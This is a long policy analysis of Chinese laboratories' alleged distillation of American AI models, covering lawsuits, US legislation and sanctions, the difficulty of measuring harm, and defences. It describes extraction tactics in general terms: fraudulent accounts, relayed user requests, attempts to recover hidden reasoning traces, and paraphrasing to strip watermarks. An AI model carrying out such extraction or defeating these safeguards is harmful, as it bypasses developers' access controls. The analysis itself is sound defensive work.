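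Copyright in the answers is a weaker basis for a claim. American copyright law protects only works with a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in March 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a case about a machine-made picture. Text that Claude writes without substantial human contribution therefore probably has no copyright. Anthropic and OpenAI also assign to the customer any rights they hold in an answer. Copyright protects wording rather than skill, so it would not cover a student model that solves problems as its teacher does but explains its solutions in different words.

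A trade-secret claim requires information that the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret and that the defendant got by improper means. A model's weights fit this description well, but its answers do not, because the company sells them to the public. American law also allows reverse engineering (studying a product to work out how it functions), so a patent is usually better protection for an invention that others can reverse-engineer. The law firm Steptoe observes that secrecy seemed to suit AI models' obscure inner workings, but that these may be more accessible than developers assumed.

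Hidden reasoning traces probably support a trade secret claim better than ordinary answers do, because Anthropic takes measures to hide them that a copier has to defeat. However, Just Security considers it a novel question whether systematically extracted outputs can be trade secrets.

OpenEvidence's suit against Pathway, filed in a federal court in Massachusetts, might have settled part of that question. It alleged theft of trade secrets, computer fraud, breach of contract, unfair competition and getting around protections on copyrighted material. The trade-secret claim interested lawyers most, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025).

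In June 2025 Pathway asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that OpenEvidence had not identified any non-public information that Pathway had accessed, and that questioning a model through a public interface was lawful reverse engineering, according to an article on the legal site JD Supra. In a column about a related suit, the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) asks whether details can still be a trade secret if the model freely outputs them.

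The court never decided OpenEvidence's trade-secrets suit against Pathway. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence dropped the suit in October 2025, after Doximity bought Pathway. OpenEvidence was suing Doximity separately over similar allegations. It kept the right to sue again and planned to pursue the Pathway allegations in the Doximity case. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), a legal guide, concludes that the Pathway case left the important questions it raised unanswered.

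Even a win for OpenEvidence would have been of limited use to Anthropic. A system prompt is a definite text that a court can compare with whatever the competitor has. It would be much harder to show exactly what a competitor took if it had copied a skill, such as planning a long programming task, because the skill is spread over billions of weights.

Just Security suggests that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, may be a better fit, because the copiers used fraudulent credentials to get past access restrictions. The act is easier to apply to a stolen API key than to a paid account opened under a false name. The Supreme Court ruled in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that someone who is allowed to use part of a system does not break this law merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. A copier's lawyers would argue that the company let the customer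 in, and the company would reply that it had barred that customer, who got in only by deception. Prosecutors could charge the people responsible but could not easily arrest anyone in China.

### Washington's measures

The US government has also responded, but mostly without penalties:

| Measure | Date in 2026 | What it does about copying | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| House bill H.R. 8283 | 15 April | would create a public list of offenders and allow sanctions | approved by committee, not yet law in mid-November |
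| White House memorandum NSTM-4 | 23 April | promises to share information and explore penalties | issued |
| Presidential memorandum | 5 June | tells agencies to work with companies on protecting their models | issued |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | 22 October | would have the standards agency NIST define distillation attacks and develop voluntary standards | referred to committee |
| Commerce Department rule on overseas computing | 19 November | nothing directly; restricts Chinese companies' access to advanced chips abroad | in force |

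Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes the April memorandum as groundwork. Michael Kratsios, who signed it, committed the administration to sharing what it knows with AI companies, helping them coordinate their defences and developing best practices with them. His only promise on penalties was to "explore a range of measures". The day after the memorandum, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message.

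AI companies remain cautious about sharing evidence with one another because they are unsure what antitrust law allows competitors to exchange. The Law Reform Institute, where the Just Security author works, has asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to clarify what is allowed, as the agencies did for cybersecurity information in 2014.

H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, goes furthest. Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives in April 2026. It would define a model extraction attack as taking a closed model's capabilities without permission in order to build or improve another model. The copier must also have bypassed access controls, used false credentials or broken terms that specifically forbid such use. Officials could infer the purpose from clues much like those Anthropic uses: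 the volume of requests, their concentration on particular skills, the coordination of accounts, or a match with another model's development schedule.

The State Department would have 180 days to identify the foreign companies that had carried out such attacks, and would publish their names. A committee of officials would then vote on whether to add companies to the Entity List, a Commerce Department register of foreign organisations that American firms need a licence to supply with controlled goods. The president could also freeze the companies' assets, but would not have to. Just Security supports this discretion because a threat that the president can withdraw gives the companies a reason to stop.

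The bill as introduced has some gaps. Its definition depends on querying the model, so it is unclear whether a company that only bought transcripts would count. The Entity List provision appears to cover only attacks after the government completes its first assessment, which would leave out the campaigns of 2026, although the power to freeze assets has no such limit. The bill would also punish only foreigners, which supports part of Beijing's complaint. The Shanghai researchers who trained Qwen on o1's answers could fall under it if OpenAI's terms forbade their project, while American researchers who did the same thing could not.

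The House Foreign Affairs Committee amended the bill and approved it 43–0, according to The Lobby's bill tracker page, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). Supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, but on 15 November *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass it. A joint report by the House committees, dated 20 November, also recommends imposing costs on illicit extraction. Congress has not settled who should define the offence. H.R. 8283 proposed a definition, but MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* reports that the October bill, which came six months later, would leave the definition to NIST and industry.

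### Sanctions and China's response

The administration could impose sanctions without a new law. Just Security proposes three stages, starting with adding DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the Entity List. In the second stage, the president would declare a national emergency over the copying, bar American cloud companies from providing these laboratories with computing power for training, and freeze the assets of the individuals and proxy operators involved. Full sanctions on the laboratories would follow only if they continued. Adding a company to the Entity List requires only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that it is acting against American security or foreign-policy interests, a much lower standard of proof than a court would require.

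*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had added no company to the Entity List because of distillation. Zhipu's experience suggests that listing alone may not achieve much. The Commerce Department listed the company in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's armed forces. Zhipu has since released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 and, if Anthropic is right, run a large distillation campaign. Just Security acknowledges that other listed Chinese companies have set up new, unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks, and that listing does not stop a company from renting computing power abroad.

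Stronger sanctions would also hurt American companies that have built products on Chinese models. China could retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, which the United States has little capacity to refine. According to Just Security, such restrictions are more likely to hurt than action against American AI companies, because those companies sell little in China.

China's commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures but has not said what they would be. The foreign ministry's response was milder: on 9 September its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, attributed China's progress in AI to self-reliance and international cooperation, asked the United States not to smear China with false accusations, and called for the two countries to work together more closely, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

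The American measure with the greatest immediate effect is a Commerce Department rule that does not mention copying. Since 19 November, the rule has required licences for certain overseas data centres that provide large amounts of advanced computing power to companies based in China. VOA reports that some operators that already provide these services need permission to continue after 17 February 2027, and that the department will consider each request separately. Moonshot relies heavily on foreign data centres. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more if it lost access to them entirely.

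The rule applies to Chinese companies whether or not they have copied anyone's model, so a laboratory cannot escape it by giving up distillation. The rule may make copying less useful, because a laboratory still needs computing power to pretrain a strong student model. But a laboratory that can no longer carry out large training runs also has more reason to train on a competitor's answers, which can improve its model with less computing power.

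## Why the immediate damage is hard to measure

Copying a model leaves the original working, with no servers offline or files missing, so its owner can keep selling the same answers. Google Threat Intelligence Group says extraction does not usually put ordinary users at risk, because it does not threaten the confidentiality, availability or integrity of an AI service. The risk falls mainly on companies that develop models or sell access to them.

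Google published that assessment in February 2026, and later allegations suggest some exceptions. People whose requests Moonshot and DeepSeek relayed to Claude lost control of confidential data, and copiers who use stolen API keys run up bills in other people's names. But most of the suspected damage is sales that American companies lost, or break-ins that would have failed without a copied model, and neither appears in any log.

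### From exchanges to harm

To show that a campaign caused a loss, someone would have to establish five things in turn:

| Link | What someone has observed | Who observed it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanges collected | requests, accounts, payment details | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | campaigns nobody noticed, innocent traffic counted by mistake |
| Data used in training | requests that prepare answers for training | mainly Anthropic | how much of the data went into which model |
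| Ability gained | test scores of finished models | AISI, CAISI, Epoch AI | how much of the score came from copied answers |
| Product or attack enabled | products on sale, models found in intrusions | customers, security companies | whether a model without copied data would have done as well |
| Loss suffered | stolen records, cancelled contracts | victims, investigators | how much of the loss would have happened anyway |

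No outsider can see the whole copying process. Anthropic sees the requests it receives but not the training that follows, while AISI can test a finished model without knowing what its maker trained it on. Only the copier can see both the requests and the training, and it has good reasons not to disclose them.

Evidence on the second link is surprisingly good because some laboratories used Claude to run the copying itself. SenseTime allegedly had Claude write its distillation software and monitor the training, which gave Anthropic an unusually direct view of the process. It is less clear how much data the laboratories kept. Anthropic attributes 23 million exchanges to Moonshot but says only that the company saved "at least a portion" of the customer requests it relayed.

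The uncertainty also grows with each step of the estimate. Suppose an analyst could estimate the data used, the ability gained and the resulting sales, each to within a factor of two. If all three estimates erred in the same direction, the final figure could be off by a factor of eight.

### Flaws in the reported figures

The counts of exchanges are the firmest numbers available, but even adding them up is awkward. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an interactive summary from the Washington think tank Special Competitive Studies Project, gives a headline total of more than 44.8 million exchanges with Claude. The figures it lists for four companies add up to more:

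28.8 + 13 + 3.4 + 0.15 = 45.35 million

SCSP points out the mismatch without explaining it. The totals probably differ because the headline figure adds Alibaba's 28.8 million to the rounded "over 16 million" that Anthropic gave in February for the other three companies, whose separate figures add up to 16.55 million. All these numbers are minimums, so the two totals are compatible, but neither is a precise count.

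A bigger problem is that SCSP's total was out of date when it appeared in October. It uses Anthropic's disclosures from February and June, but the September report had since attributed 189.9 million exchanges to five companies. Adding February's figures brings that to about 206 million. Adding the June figure for Alibaba would bring it to 235 million, but would count many exchanges twice.

The companies are also hard to compare because their figures cover different periods. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges took place over 14 days, while Moonshot's 23 million came from a period of up to three months. DeepSeek may have been copying faster, or Anthropic may have published only DeepSeek's busiest two weeks.

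Anthropic, which produced these counts, also has an interest in them. In the same February post, it used them to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China, a policy it had long supported. That is no reason to think it invented the figures, but they could be too high or too low. They may include some legitimate traffic, since the Frontier Model Forum accepts that every collection method it describes has innocent uses. CNAS thinks the true volume is probably far larger, because the companies can report only what they detect.

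Training value would be hard to judge even from a perfect count. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article in his newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert estimated that February's exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. He thought this amount could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, and compared it with the 20 billion tokens of worked examples used for Olmo 3, an open American model. But he called quantity a crude measure of impact, since answers from some teacher models unexpectedly make a student model worse.

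He also dismissed DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as negligible. That was fair in February, but the fortnight in July involved about 80 times as many exchanges.

In a later article, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert estimates that a set of worked examples usually contains around a million prompts. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges therefore probably do not correspond to 151 million training examples. An agent may need 150 exchanges to finish one long programming task, and at that rate the campaign would amount to about a million tasks.

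### The agencies' list of models

The joint advisory from NSA, CISA and FBI might have supplied a check on the companies' claims. It names 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were not the only ones that came too late for the original V3, from December 2024, and R1, from January 2025:

| Model on the agencies' list | Release | Available before R1? | Available by the end of June 2025? |
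|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | yes | yes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | yes | yes |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | no | yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and Flash Preview | spring 2025 | no | yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | no | yes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | no | no |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | no | no |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | no | no |
| "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano" | no models with exactly these names | unclear | unclear |

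Only two of the 12 models were certainly available in time for the original R1. "GPT-4 Mini" could be a third, if the agencies meant GPT-4o mini, which came out in July 2024. Four of the 12 came out after June 2025.

Most of the list would be valid if it covered DeepSeek's later updates to R1 and V3, but it then couldn't help explain R1's original success. The list also omits o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI was already selling when R1 came out. According to Interconnects, OpenAI's own complaint about R1 centred on o1-style reasoning.

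Lambert gives another reason to doubt the advisory's claim about Fable and Kimi K3. He thinks Fable came out too late to have affected K3, though it could help later models. DeepSeek and Moonshot may still have copied, but the advisory does not establish which copied answers contributed to which model, and it gives no quantities for individual models that would help estimate the answers' effect.

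### What would have happened anyway

Suppose a rival's model scores 40 on a test. The rival collects a competitor's answers, trains on them, and releases a new model that scores 60. It would be wrong to credit copying with all 20 points, because the rival's engineers were also improving the model in other ways. If the new model would have scored 52 without the copied answers, then

effect of copying = 60 − 52 = 8 points

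share of the improvement = 8 / (60 − 40) = 40%

The 60 is a measurement, but the 52 is a guess about a model that nobody trained, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Assumed score without copying | Points due to copying | Share of the 20-point improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 100% |
| 44 | 16 | 80% |
| 48 | 12 | 60% |
| 52 | 8 | 40% |
| 56 | 4 | 20% |
| 60 | 0 | 0% |

Each point added to the guess at the missing score lowers copying's share by five percentage points. Two experts who guessed 48 and 56 would be only eight points apart, but the first would call copying the main cause and the second would call it a minor one.

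The guess also depends on what the rival would have done if it hadn't copied the model. It could have left the time and money unspent, paid specialists to write worked solutions, or used a free open-weight model as its teacher. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post by someone who works at the American AI company Zyphra, argues that China has plenty of human experts, but its laboratories copy models because that is cheaper and less trouble than managing them. CNAS instead takes the small size of China's industry for expert-written data as a sign that the laboratories depend on American models. The industry's size fits two explanations equally well, that laboratories can't do without copying or that copying leaves little demand for expert-written data.

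CNAS also argues that capable companies in a fierce market would not run such large campaigns unless they paid off. That is probably right, but it shows only that the benefit exceeds the cost. If each exchange costs a few cents, a laboratory can profit from even a small improvement.

Causes can also reinforce one another. Copied solutions can help a model start solving problems that it then learns from by trial and error, known as reinforcement learning. Suppose the rival that scored 60 would have reached 52 with its own reinforcement learning alone, but only 43 with copied answers alone. Removing the copied answers would lower its score by 8 points, and removing the reinforcement learning would lower it by 17. These add up to 25 points, which is more than the whole improvement. Percentages calculated this way need not add up to 100, so two people can truthfully say that the improvement depended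 on different things, one naming copying and the other engineering.

### The gap between American and Chinese models

The argument over how China has been catching up depends on the same calculation. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, according to The Straits Times, and called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and none estimated where Chinese models would be without distillation.

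How much the gap has narrowed depends on the dates. SCSP reads approximate values off a chart of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. The American lead fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. In a later comparison, Fable 5 leads Kimi K3 by five points. If distillation caused more than half of the narrowing between September 2023 and November 2025, the lead in November 2025 would have been at least 17.5 points without it, but nobody has published evidence for such a figure.

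The timing also does not fit a simple account in which copying narrowed the lead. Most of the narrowing came before the campaigns for which Anthropic has published counts, and the lead grew during much of 2025, even though the agencies say several Chinese companies were distilling then. Copying might still have kept the lead from growing further. SCSP itself warns that the convergence does not prove that copying caused it.

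Some researchers doubt that Chinese models have done much catching up. According to Epoch AI, they have trailed American models by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, argues that evaluations have consistently put Chinese models behind, and that Americans overestimate China's progress because they fear losing a race. Even if the lag is steady, copying could still contribute a lot, since a laboratory that copies each new American model will always be somewhat behind.

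DeepSeek's own account of R1 comes closest to a real comparison. DeepSeek's researchers denied deliberately adding OpenAI's answers to the base model's web data. They also told the reviewers of the R1 paper, published in Nature in September 2025, that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. That denial is DeepSeek's word against OpenAI's, but the paper also describes an experiment in which DeepSeek trained a sister model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, without worked solutions to imitate. R1-Zero's score on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to more than 70%, while R1, which did start with worked solutions, scored 79.8%.

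*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* cites R1-Zero as proof that a laboratory can develop reasoning without a teacher. R1-Zero is strong evidence for mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. But it started from the same base model as R1, so it was also trained on whatever text from OpenAI's models was in the web data, and its results cannot show how a model trained without such text would have done. The result also depends on having a strong base model. In DeepSeek's tests, a much smaller Qwen model did far worse with reinforcement learning alone than with distillation from R1. Copying may therefore matter much more to a small developer than to DeepSeek.

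Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers the question in terms of computing power, on which Anthropic spent more than ten times as much in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. From what it calls patchy evidence, Epoch AI guesses that distillation could make a laboratory's computing power go several times further, but not ten times. Ability tends to rise with the logarithm of computing power, so on that scale a twofold saving would make up 30% of a tenfold disadvantage, a threefold saving 48%, and a fivefold saving 70%. Epoch AI's estimate is therefore too imprecise to show whether distillation closes most of the gap.

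Helen Toner, who heads a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, said in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that public information does not make clear how important distillation is. She thought it unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies could follow so quickly. She also pointed to other ways American know-how can leak. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages, and in spring 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to American laboratories. She did not say that either theft had helped a Chinese developer, but such leaks would have much the same effect on test scores as distillation.

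Chinese researchers' remarks give some support to the official's view. CNAS quotes Wang Xiang of Fudan University, who said that Chinese companies must end their "reliance on shortcuts". But Lambert thinks distillation is becoming less important as laboratories put more effort into reinforcement learning, where a model has to generate its own attempts. On the public evidence, distillation has probably helped most Chinese developers to some extent, but it has not been proved to be the main cause.

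### Lost sales

The White House warned in its April memorandum that copiers could release products that seem comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. The passage, as quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, gives no figure for lost sales, and neither do Anthropic's accounts of the campaigns in February and September.

A rival's revenue is a poor substitute for that figure. Imagine that a Chinese company sells $100 million of access to its model a year, and that its model scores 60 instead of 52 because of copying. The calculation might go like this, with invented numbers:

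| Step | Assumption | Amount left |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's yearly sales | – | $100 million |
| Sales in countries where the American company operates | 40% | $40 million |
| Sales to customers who would have rejected the weaker model | 25% | $10 million |
| Sales to those who would have chosen the American company instead | 30% | $3 million |
| The same work at the American company's prices | five times the price, half the usage | $7.5 million |

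The first step matters a lot for Anthropic, which refuses to sell in China and so cannot lose customers there. The third row is the hardest to estimate because it depends on the missing score of 52. The loss falls to $3 million if only 10% of customers would have rejected the weaker model, and rises to $15 million if half would have. Many of the others might have bought a different cheap model.

Price cuts may cost a company more than lost customers do. If an American company with yearly sales of $5 billion had to cut its prices by 1% to compete, and sold no more as a result, it would lose $50 million a year. But only part of any price cut would be due to copying, because the company also competes with other American companies, and its rivals would have kept improving even without copied answers. An estimate of the company's losses would also have to subtract whatever the copiers paid it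 for their queries.

### Harm from intrusions

Part of the harm from cyberattacks is visible. Victims can list stolen records, and investigators can sometimes name the model the intruder used. But the number of victims may be uncertain. CrowdStrike's estimate of the break-ins in the Vapor Panda campaign was many times the number it had confirmed.

Anthropic uses the word "uplift" for the additional harm that someone causes with AI compared with what they would have done without it. This is useful for judging the effect of AI as a whole, but it is the wrong comparison for copying. Suppose that a gang tries to break into 100 companies, and that its success depends on its tools as follows:

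| Tools | Successful break-ins |
|---|---|
| No AI | 12 |
| Best other model the gang could get | 25 |
| Open-weight model, if its maker had not copied anyone | 27 |
| The same model with copied training data | 30 |

Copying accounted for only three of the 18 break-ins that AI added. If the gang could have carried out 29 break-ins with another model, copying would have added just one. The estimate also changes if the gang chose the open-weight model for privacy, because a better closed model would then not be a true alternative.

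People do switch between models in this way. Anthropic describes a platform for life scientists whose developer used a competitor's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse. That case concerned biology, but Zhipu and the operators of ARTEX also turned to less protected models when safeguards hindered them.

Evidence that a model can carry out attacks does not measure the losses it has caused. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reports that in October 2026, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser before users had received those fixes. That is a serious capability for anyone to have, but the finding does not show that criminals used it, or that GLM-5.3 would have failed without the exchanges Zhipu collected.

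Copying might mainly make a capability available sooner. Open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, according to an analysis by Epoch AI. If the gap would have been seven months without copying, the harm is whatever attackers did with the extra three months. At ten additional successful intrusions a month, that would be 30 intrusions. Even a short delay can be valuable if defenders use it to fix important software, so the damage does not depend only on the number of months.

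### Evidence that would help

Tests of a model's origin could show whether its maker trained it on answers from another company's model. For example, the other company could plant a faint statistical signal in its model's answers. In a simple version, software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary in half at each word and slightly favours one half. Readers notice nothing, but a model trained on enough of the answers may pick up the preference. An unrelated model would choose words from the favoured half about 50% of the time. If a suspect model does so 52% of the time over 10,000 words, the excess is four standard errors, which would happen by chance about once in 30,000 tests. Over 400 words, the same 52% could easily occur by chance.

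Other tests need no planted signal. They put the same diagnostic questions to the original, the suspected copy and some unrelated models, and check whether the suspected copy agrees with the original unusually often. False accusations are a real danger. Suppose a test catches 90% of copied models but also flags 5% of independent ones. Among 100 models, ten of them copies, it would flag an average of nine copies and 4.5 independent models, so a third of its accusations would be wrong.

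A copier can also try to remove a planted signal by paraphrasing the answers or translating them into French and back. Liu and colleagues tested both methods and found that weakening the signal can also make the copy less able and less faithful. They report detection separately from ability, because a model can carry the signal without having gained much from the answers. A developer could also pick up the signal innocently by training on marked answers from public web pages. Even a reliable positive result would therefore show only that a model was trained on marked answers.

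To test the third link, researchers would ideally train the same Chinese base model twice, with and without the copied answers. CNAS points out that outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and that a full-scale run would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. More realistically, researchers could publish smaller experiments that train identical student models on zero, one million, 10 million and 100 million exchanges. This would give some idea of how much a reported number of exchanges improves a model. They would need to try several teacher models, because Lambert reports that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Results for short problems also might not apply to agents that work for days.

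Existing experiments have not established how much distillation helps. Epoch AI found that distilling R1 into Qwen models raised their scores on a science test as much as several times more pretraining computation would have, and on a mathematics test as much as orders of magnitude more. Olmo 3 beat comparable open models with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe, so that saving is an upper limit on what distillation contributed.

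Cutting off access may provide the most informative evidence, because experts' predictions about its effects differ enough to test. If distillation is the main cause of China's progress, losing it should slow every laboratory that relied on it. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* predicts little effect. *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, published in Interconnected (a different newsletter from Lambert's), predicts a temporary setback that would hurt independent laboratories more than large technology companies with their own data.

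Reports that extraction has fallen since American companies strengthened their defences may provide a first opportunity. Suppose that independent laboratories and large technology companies were both improving by ten points every six months, and that after the cut the independents improve by six and the large companies by nine. Then

(6 − 10) − (9 − 10) = −3 points

The large companies' one-point slowdown estimates the effect of everything else that changed, which leaves three points for the independents' greater reliance on copying. The method underestimates the total effect if the large companies were copying too, as Alibaba allegedly was on the largest scale of all. It also fails if something else affects the independents more at the same time, as the American restrictions on overseas computing that took effect in November 2026 could do to Moonshot. Finally, a laboratory can train for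 months on answers it has already saved, so its first model after the cut might show no slowdown even if copying had mattered a great deal.

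## Long-term risks to proprietary systems and the cost of protecting them

Nobody yet knows how much copying has cost American developers, but the developers and the US government expect that over several years it will make research less profitable, shorten the American lead, weaken chip export controls, spread dangerous abilities permanently and help foreign armies and police. The developers' defences against copying also affect honest customers.

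### Lower returns on research

A company pays for research up front and recovers the money while its model is better than its rivals', a period that copying can shorten. Diao and colleagues argue that this weakens the incentive to keep investing in fundamental research. Jiang goes further and calls a provider's investment "effectively expropriated" once someone can reproduce its model's abilities for tens of dollars, though nobody has copied a leading model that cheaply.

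Suppose a product costs $150 million to develop and earns extra profit only while it leads. If it earns $22 million a month for *L* months, then

result = $22 million × L − $150 million

The company gains $70 million with a ten-month lead and loses $18 million with a six-month lead. It needs a lead of about 6.8 months to break even.

The loss also depends on when the money comes in. Each of these three products would earn $220 million in ten months:

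| Extra profit per month | Earned in ten months | Earned in six months | Result after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady, $22 million | $220 million | $132 million | −$18 million |
| Rising from $4 million to $40 million | $220 million | $84 million | −$66 million |
| Falling from $40 million to $4 million | $220 million | $180 million | +$30 million |

Software that hospitals must approve before they buy it would resemble the rising case. A general coding model probably resembles the falling one, because other American companies catch up with it too. Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example, both appeared in April 2026. The example assumes that copying caused all four lost months. If the rival would have caught up after eight months without copying, copying cost the steady product $44 million instead of $88 million.

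A shorter lead over competitors can also encourage research, since a company that expects to lose its advantage in six months has to start on the next model sooner. Customers benefit from the lower prices. But a shorter lead encourages research only while that research still pays for itself, so the risk of discouraging it is greatest for expensive projects that customers adopt slowly.

### A shorter American lead

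In their September advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI say that copying has significantly shortened Chinese companies' development times and threatens American technological leadership.

Recent estimates put Chinese models roughly four to seven months behind. Epoch AI's average lag since 2023 is seven months, and its average for open-weight models from all countries since January 2026 is four. CAISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2 implies a lag of six months in general ability. Most of these estimates compare public releases, so they exclude anything a company has built but not released.

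Copying can shorten this lag but has trouble eliminating it, because a student needs a teacher that already exists. MiniMax redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours, but it still had to collect answers, clean them, train on them and test the result. Suppose all that takes five months. The teacher is then five months old when the copy comes out, and the copy falls further behind until its maker releases another. If the maker releases a model every *n* months and the frontier advances steadily, then

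average lag = 5 + n/2 months

With a release every six months, the lag grows from five months to 11 between releases and averages eight. With one release a year, it averages 11. On these assumptions, losing its foreign data centres would add three months to Moonshot's average lag if the loss slowed its releases from every six months to once a year, even if it copied as quickly as before.

A laboratory can improve a student model beyond its teacher, but that takes a strong base model and a lot of computing power. Copying alone is therefore unlikely to put China ahead, though the agencies are right that it can shorten the American lead.

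### Weaker export controls

The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China partly to preserve its lead in AI. Anthropic argues that distillation undermines these controls by giving Chinese laboratories another way to close the gap. It adds that people unaware of the copying wrongly take the laboratories' fast progress as evidence that the controls have failed.

Anthropic also says that large-scale extraction requires advanced chips. If so, the controls limit copying too, which weakens the claim that copying defeats them. This reasoning doesn't apply to small-scale copying, since training the *s1* student took only seven chip-hours.

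A copied model needs chips to run, and distillation does not provide them. A laboratory with few chips might match an American model on a test but be unable to serve as many customers. Export controls on chips may therefore limit how many people can use a copied model more than they limit how good it is.

### Permanent spread through open weights

A provider can ban a customer or withdraw a model from sale, but nobody can recall model weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Anthropic warns that if copiers publish their models' weights, dangerous capabilities will spread "beyond any single government's control". OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, raises the same concern about hacking and biology.

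A copied model can be kept indefinitely, but the danger it poses may fade. A model that is good at finding flaws in today's software becomes less useful to intruders as defenders find and fix the same flaws, often with newer models. This offers some reassurance about hacking, at least for organisations that install updates, but much less about biological threats, because people cannot be protected quickly against a new pathogen.

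Copying may also only bring the danger forward by a few months, if an independent developer would soon have published an equally capable model.

### Military and surveillance use

In February Anthropic warned that foreign laboratories could put distilled capabilities into military, intelligence and surveillance systems without the original models' safeguards. The Jamestown Foundation found that Chinese military and security bodies were already using distilled models or planning to, which supports part of this warning.

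One of Anthropic's examples is weaker evidence because it concerns access to Claude more than copying. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, the company cited a request to analyse surveillance footage, linked to the Chinese army, that Moonshot had relayed to Claude, so the user reached the original model.

Armies and police also do not need the best model for most of this work. A model from last year can summarise documents or search records, and China already has many of its own, which it would keep even if further copying stopped. Stopping copying could matter more where a small advantage is decisive, such as in finding an unknown flaw in an enemy's network before the enemy fixes it.

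### Hiding the reasoning

American companies have put most effort into protecting their models' reasoning traces, which make especially good training data. OpenAI tested its newest protections with automated attackers that adapted to the model's responses. Attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current request, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*.

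Even a 0.2% success rate can be enough for a patient copier, who needs only one working method. At that rate, the laboratory that tried over 12,000 techniques on Claude would have succeeded about 24 times. The provider would then have to notice the larger campaign that followed.

OpenAI also studied how much a model's hidden reasoning helps someone copy it. It trained two versions of the same pretrained student model on a teacher model's programming and defensive security work. One version learned from the exact reasoning traces, and the other from what a customer normally sees: the final answers, summaries of the reasoning and the model's tool use. After this first stage, the version trained on exact traces generally did better on hacking tests. After further training by reinforcement learning, it did better only when both versions could use the most computing power that OpenAI tested, according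 to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*. With less computing power, the version trained on summaries did better.

OpenAI concludes that protecting the traces may still limit the spread of hacking skills. But the result suggests that a copier who can afford more training loses fairly little by working from summaries. Protecting the traces also prevents honest customers from checking the steps behind an answer or finding the one that went wrong.

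### The reported fall of up to 99%

In October 2026 The Tribune reported in a headline that Anthropic had cut data harvesting by up to 99%. Anthropic's original announcement, *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), is more cautious, citing "early evidence" of a fall of around 90 to 99%.

The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes Anthropic as saying that copiers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, a fall of 90% to 99%. Of every 1,000 tokens that copiers used to collect, they would still get 100 after a 90% fall and 10 after a 99% fall. The figure covers only Claude's reasoning, and copiers can still train on its ordinary answers. It also covers only the copying that Anthropic can recognise.

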